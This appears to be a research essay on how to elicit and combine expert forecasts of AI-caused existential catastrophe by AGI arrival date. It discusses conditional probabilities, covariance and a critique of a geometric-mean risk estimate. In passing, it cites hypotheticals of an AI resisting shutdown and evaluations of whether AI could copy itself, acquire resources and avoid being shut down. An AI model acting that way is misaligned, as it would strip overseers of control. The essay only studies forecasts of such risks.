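*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on asking experts how uncertain quantities are related. The evidence on conditional probabilities is mixed. In an experiment by Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, MBA students judged how pairs of quantities were related, such as height and weight, or a stock and a market index. Asking for conditional probabilities was among the worst methods for coherence (giving answers that can all be true together) and ranked fourth of six for accuracy. Experts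 in the reviewed studies also rated conditional and joint probabilities as the hardest to judge.

Asking for joint probabilities, such as the chance that AGI arrives in the 2040s and causes a catastrophe, was the least accurate method in the same experiment. People tend to overestimate the chance that two things both happen. Asking directly for a correlation worked better, but a single correlation can't describe the shape of a risk curve, such as whether the risk falls steadily or stays high until 2045 and then drops.

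Case studies still favor conditional probabilities, because analysts can often put them straight into a model. The same is true here, since the formula for the overall risk uses p(t). Werner and colleagues also describe several ways to help experts answer:

- Training them until they are familiar with this kind of question.
- Asking for the probability under several different conditions.
- Giving them a table of joint probabilities, which greatly improved coherence in a study by Moskowitz and Sarin.
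- Asking about frequencies, such as how many of 100 futures with AGI in the 2040s would end in catastrophe. This made questions about single quantities easier and the answers more accurate.

The review also cites a view that people can judge a probability more easily given a quantity's exact value than given only that it is above some threshold. If this applies to dates, experts should find it easier to judge the probability of catastrophe given AGI in 2040 than given AGI by 2070, because the second requires them to average over decades.

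None of this shows that experts can judge the risk from AGI accurately. Researchers could check the students' answers about height and weight against data, but there is no such data for existential catastrophes. A better procedure can make an expert's answers consistent and easier to interpret, but the answers may still be wrong.

### What if the expert thinks a date is unlikely?

Kokotajlo is uncertain about the risk if AGI arrives late, partly because late arrival is hard to imagine. An expert who expects AGI by 2035 has to work out what could delay it until after 2060 before judging how dangerous it would be then.

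Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that two forecasters given the same condition may picture very different events. If both are told to assume that an AI resists being shut down, one who expects dangerous AI might imagine it defying a powerful government, while one who doesn't might imagine a harmless incident that only technically meets the definition. Experts told to assume a late arrival may likewise imagine different reasons for it.

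Asking for the joint probability and dividing by the chance of arrival doesn't solve this. Suppose an expert gives a 4% chance that AGI arrives after 2060, and a 1% chance that it arrives then and causes a catastrophe. The implied risk given late arrival is 25%. But if the expert rounded the 1% to the nearest percentage point, their actual estimate of that risk could be anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%.

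A method from insurance may help. Werner and colleagues describe how Arbenz and Canestraro asked actuaries about pairs of extreme losses. The actuaries listed possible causes of an extreme loss in one area. For each cause, they estimated its probability given that such a loss had happened, and the probability that it would produce an extreme loss in the second area. Multiplying the two probabilities for each cause and adding the results gave the chance of the second loss given the first. The actuaries found the method easy, but that doesn't mean their answers were accurate.

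For AGI, an expert could list reasons for a late arrival. Suppose they give a 50% chance that AGI was technically hard to build, a 30% chance that an international ban delayed it, and a 20% chance that a war did. If the risks in these cases are 10%, 25% and 40%, the risk given late arrival is

0.50 × 10% + 0.30 × 25% + 0.20 × 40% = 20.5%

Someone else can then see whether they disagree about the causes or about the danger in each case.

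### Polls that asked for risk by arrival date

Two polls from 2022 asked for AI risk by arrival date. Lifland's thread linked to one of them, in which readers could answer a separate question for each date range. The thread appeared on two forums, and one person reported voting twice because they hadn't realized both versions led to the same poll. Anyone who came across the poll could answer, so its results don't represent a defined group of experts.

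In the other poll, the Metaculus question, users' estimates of the risk fell from 50% for arrival in 2025–2029 to 15% for arrival in 2060–2099. A group's figure for late arrival includes answers both from people who expected late arrival and from people who thought it nearly impossible. A survey can account for this difference only if it records each person's probability distribution over arrival dates along with their risk estimates.

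### Why multiply before averaging?

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving and a 50% risk if it does. Another gives 30% and 2%:

| | Chance of arrival | Risk given arrival | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Second forecaster | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Average | 60% | 26% | 22.8% |

The average of their overall risks is 22.8%. Multiplying their average chance of arrival by their average risk given arrival gives only 60% × 26% = 15.6%, because the person who is more confident of arrival also expects more danger.

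The difference of 7.2 percentage points is the covariance between the two answers, which measures how far they rise and fall together across forecasters. The first forecaster is 30 points above the average for arrival and 24 points above the average for risk. The second is the same distance below on both. The covariance is the average of the two products of these distances, and each product is 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%. In general,

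average overall risk = average chance of arrival × average risk given arrival + covariance

If the forecasters swapped risks, their overall risks would be 1.8% and 15%, averaging 8.4%. The covariance would be −7.2 points, so multiplying the averages would give too high a figure.

Using medians instead of averages doesn't solve the problem. With two forecasters, the median equals the average, so multiplying medians also gives 15.6%. With more forecasters, the two medians may come from different people, as they may have in the Good Judgment forecasts.

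Adding medians across date ranges can be even more misleading. Suppose early arrival contributes 20%, 1% and 1% to three forecasters' estimates of overall risk, and late arrival contributes 1%, 20% and 1%. The median contribution is 1% for each range, which suggests an overall risk of 2%, yet two of the three forecasters estimate it at 21%. The median should therefore be taken after adding up each forecaster's contributions. It is then the middle forecaster's estimate, 21%, but it would stay the same if the highest estimate rose from 21% to 90%.

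The same principle applies to a group's risk curve. In the two-forecaster example, the average figures imply a risk given arrival of 22.8% / 60% = 38%, not 26%. The first forecaster gets three times the weight of the second because they considered arrival three times as likely. For a single date range, the group's risk is likewise an average weighted by each person's probability of arrival in that range, so people who thought arrival in that range was nearly impossible have little influence on it.

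These calculations give every forecaster equal weight overall. Analysts sometimes give more weight to experts whose past estimates were accurate, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting accuracy comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. A good record on such questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on risks decades away.

### Does uncertainty reduce the risk to 1.6%?

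Bates argued that people overestimate AI risk because they multiply single best guesses instead of accounting for uncertainty in each. He used a version of Carlsmith's chain of premises without the one about timelines, so all the probabilities assumed AGI had been invented. In each of 5,000 simulations, he picked a respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplied the answers. A single simulation could therefore combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether AI would disempower humanity.

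About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean, which for 5,000 numbers is the 5,000th root of their product. A few very small numbers can make it much lower than the ordinary average, which he put at perhaps 15%.

His explanation for the many low results is correct. One very low answer in a chain of probabilities makes the whole product low, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. Four premises at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and raising one of the 60% answers to 100% increases the result to only about 2.2%.

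But the probability of a catastrophe is the ordinary average of the possible risks, not their geometric mean. If we are equally likely to live in a world with a 0.1% risk or one with a 40% risk, the probability is about 20%, whereas the geometric mean is 2%. Bates acknowledged that readers could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and said his main result was the spread of risks. That spread could be useful, since a government might prepare differently for a low-risk world and a high-risk one. But his simulated worlds are random mixtures of different people's opinions. If half of them are low-risk, that implies a 50% chance that we live in a low-risk world only when each mixture is equally likely to be right.

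Picking each answer independently also removes any covariance between them. For the two forecasters above, his method would produce four equally likely combinations, with risks of 45%, 1.8%, 15% and 0.6%. Their average is 15.6%, the same as the product of the average answers, whereas keeping each forecaster's answers together gives 22.8%. The chance of a result above 40% falls from one half to one quarter.

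The geometric mean, however, is 5.2% whether each person's answers are kept together or sampled independently, because the same numbers are multiplied in both cases. Independent sampling therefore can't explain why Bates's 1.6% is so low. Most of the difference from the usual estimates comes from using a geometric mean.

Bates warned that his method is very sensitive to correlated inputs, and the answers to his survey may have been correlated. Respondents' direct estimates of the risk averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average answer for each premise gave 18.7%. Covariance could account for some of this difference, but people's direct estimates may also be inconsistent with their answers to the premises. Separating the two explanations would require multiplying each respondent's answers before averaging.

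The main simulation had no input for timelines, so it could not mix one person's timelines with another's risk. Bates did compare respondents who expected AGI before 2070 with those who expected it after, and found no significant difference in their risk estimates. Just seven respondents expected AGI after 2070 (three more expected it in 2070 exactly), so only a large difference would have been detectable. He also ran his method on the original probabilities from Carlsmith and Carlsmith's reviewers, which include a timelines premise. That check could pair one reviewer's timelines with another's estimate of the danger, which would distort the average if the two are related.

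### Are people who disagree about 2100 disagreeing about timing?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about existential risk from AI and 11 who were skeptical of it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed, a method known as adversarial collaboration. By the end, both could summarize the other side's arguments well, but they had hardly moved closer together:

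| Median forecast | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

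The concerned group and the skeptics differ by nearly 20 percentage points on existential catastrophe by 2100, but by only 10 points on severe harm within 1,000 years. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the whole period. One skeptic said that AGI would arrive later than the concerned group thought, would then take time to become misaligned, and would take a long time after that to kill everyone.

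However, the 1,000-year question also covers less extreme outcomes. Severe harm includes misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI lowering people's average well-being below 4 out of 10. In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Some of the agreement over 1,000 years may therefore come from the broader definition rather than the later deadline.

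Counting more outcomes doesn't always narrow the gap between the groups. Their probabilities that AI would kill over 60% of people before 2100 differed by 31 points, more than their probabilities of existential catastrophe. This suggests that the later deadline mattered, although this question left out low well-being, which could account for some of the skeptics' 30%.

Whether the dispute appears to be about timing also depends on which milestone counts as arrival. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Timelines for powerful AI therefore explain almost none of the gap between their risk estimates. Dividing each group's final risk by its chance of powerful AI still gives about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the skeptics.

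The groups' median dates for AI displacing humans are 405 years apart. To see how much of their disagreement about risk this could explain, suppose that a catastrophe requires displacement first and that displacement, if it hasn't happened yet, is equally likely in each coming year. The median dates then imply a 91% chance of displacement by 2100 for the concerned group and 12% for the skeptics. Dividing each group's final risk by its chance of displacement puts the risk of catastrophe, if displacement happens by 2100, at about 22% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics.

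Under these assumptions, adopting the skeptics' dates would lower the concerned group's risk from 20% to about 2.6%, and adopting the concerned group's dates would raise the skeptics' risk from 0.12% to 0.9%. Timing therefore accounts for a factor of about 8 in their disagreement. If the groups agreed on timing, their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 22 because they disagree about the danger after displacement.

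The split is a rough estimate. It treats each group's medians as one person's beliefs, and the skeptics might put the chance of displacement by 2100 well below 12%. If they put it at 0.5%, timing alone would explain nearly the whole gap. The milestone is also ambiguous. A commenter on the institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to rely on AI advisers that served their interests.

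The disagreement may also last. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their forecasts closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of forecasters. The groups were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so timing could account for a different share of disagreements among other experts. To measure that share directly, a survey could ask each person for the chance of displacement in each period and the risk if it happens then.
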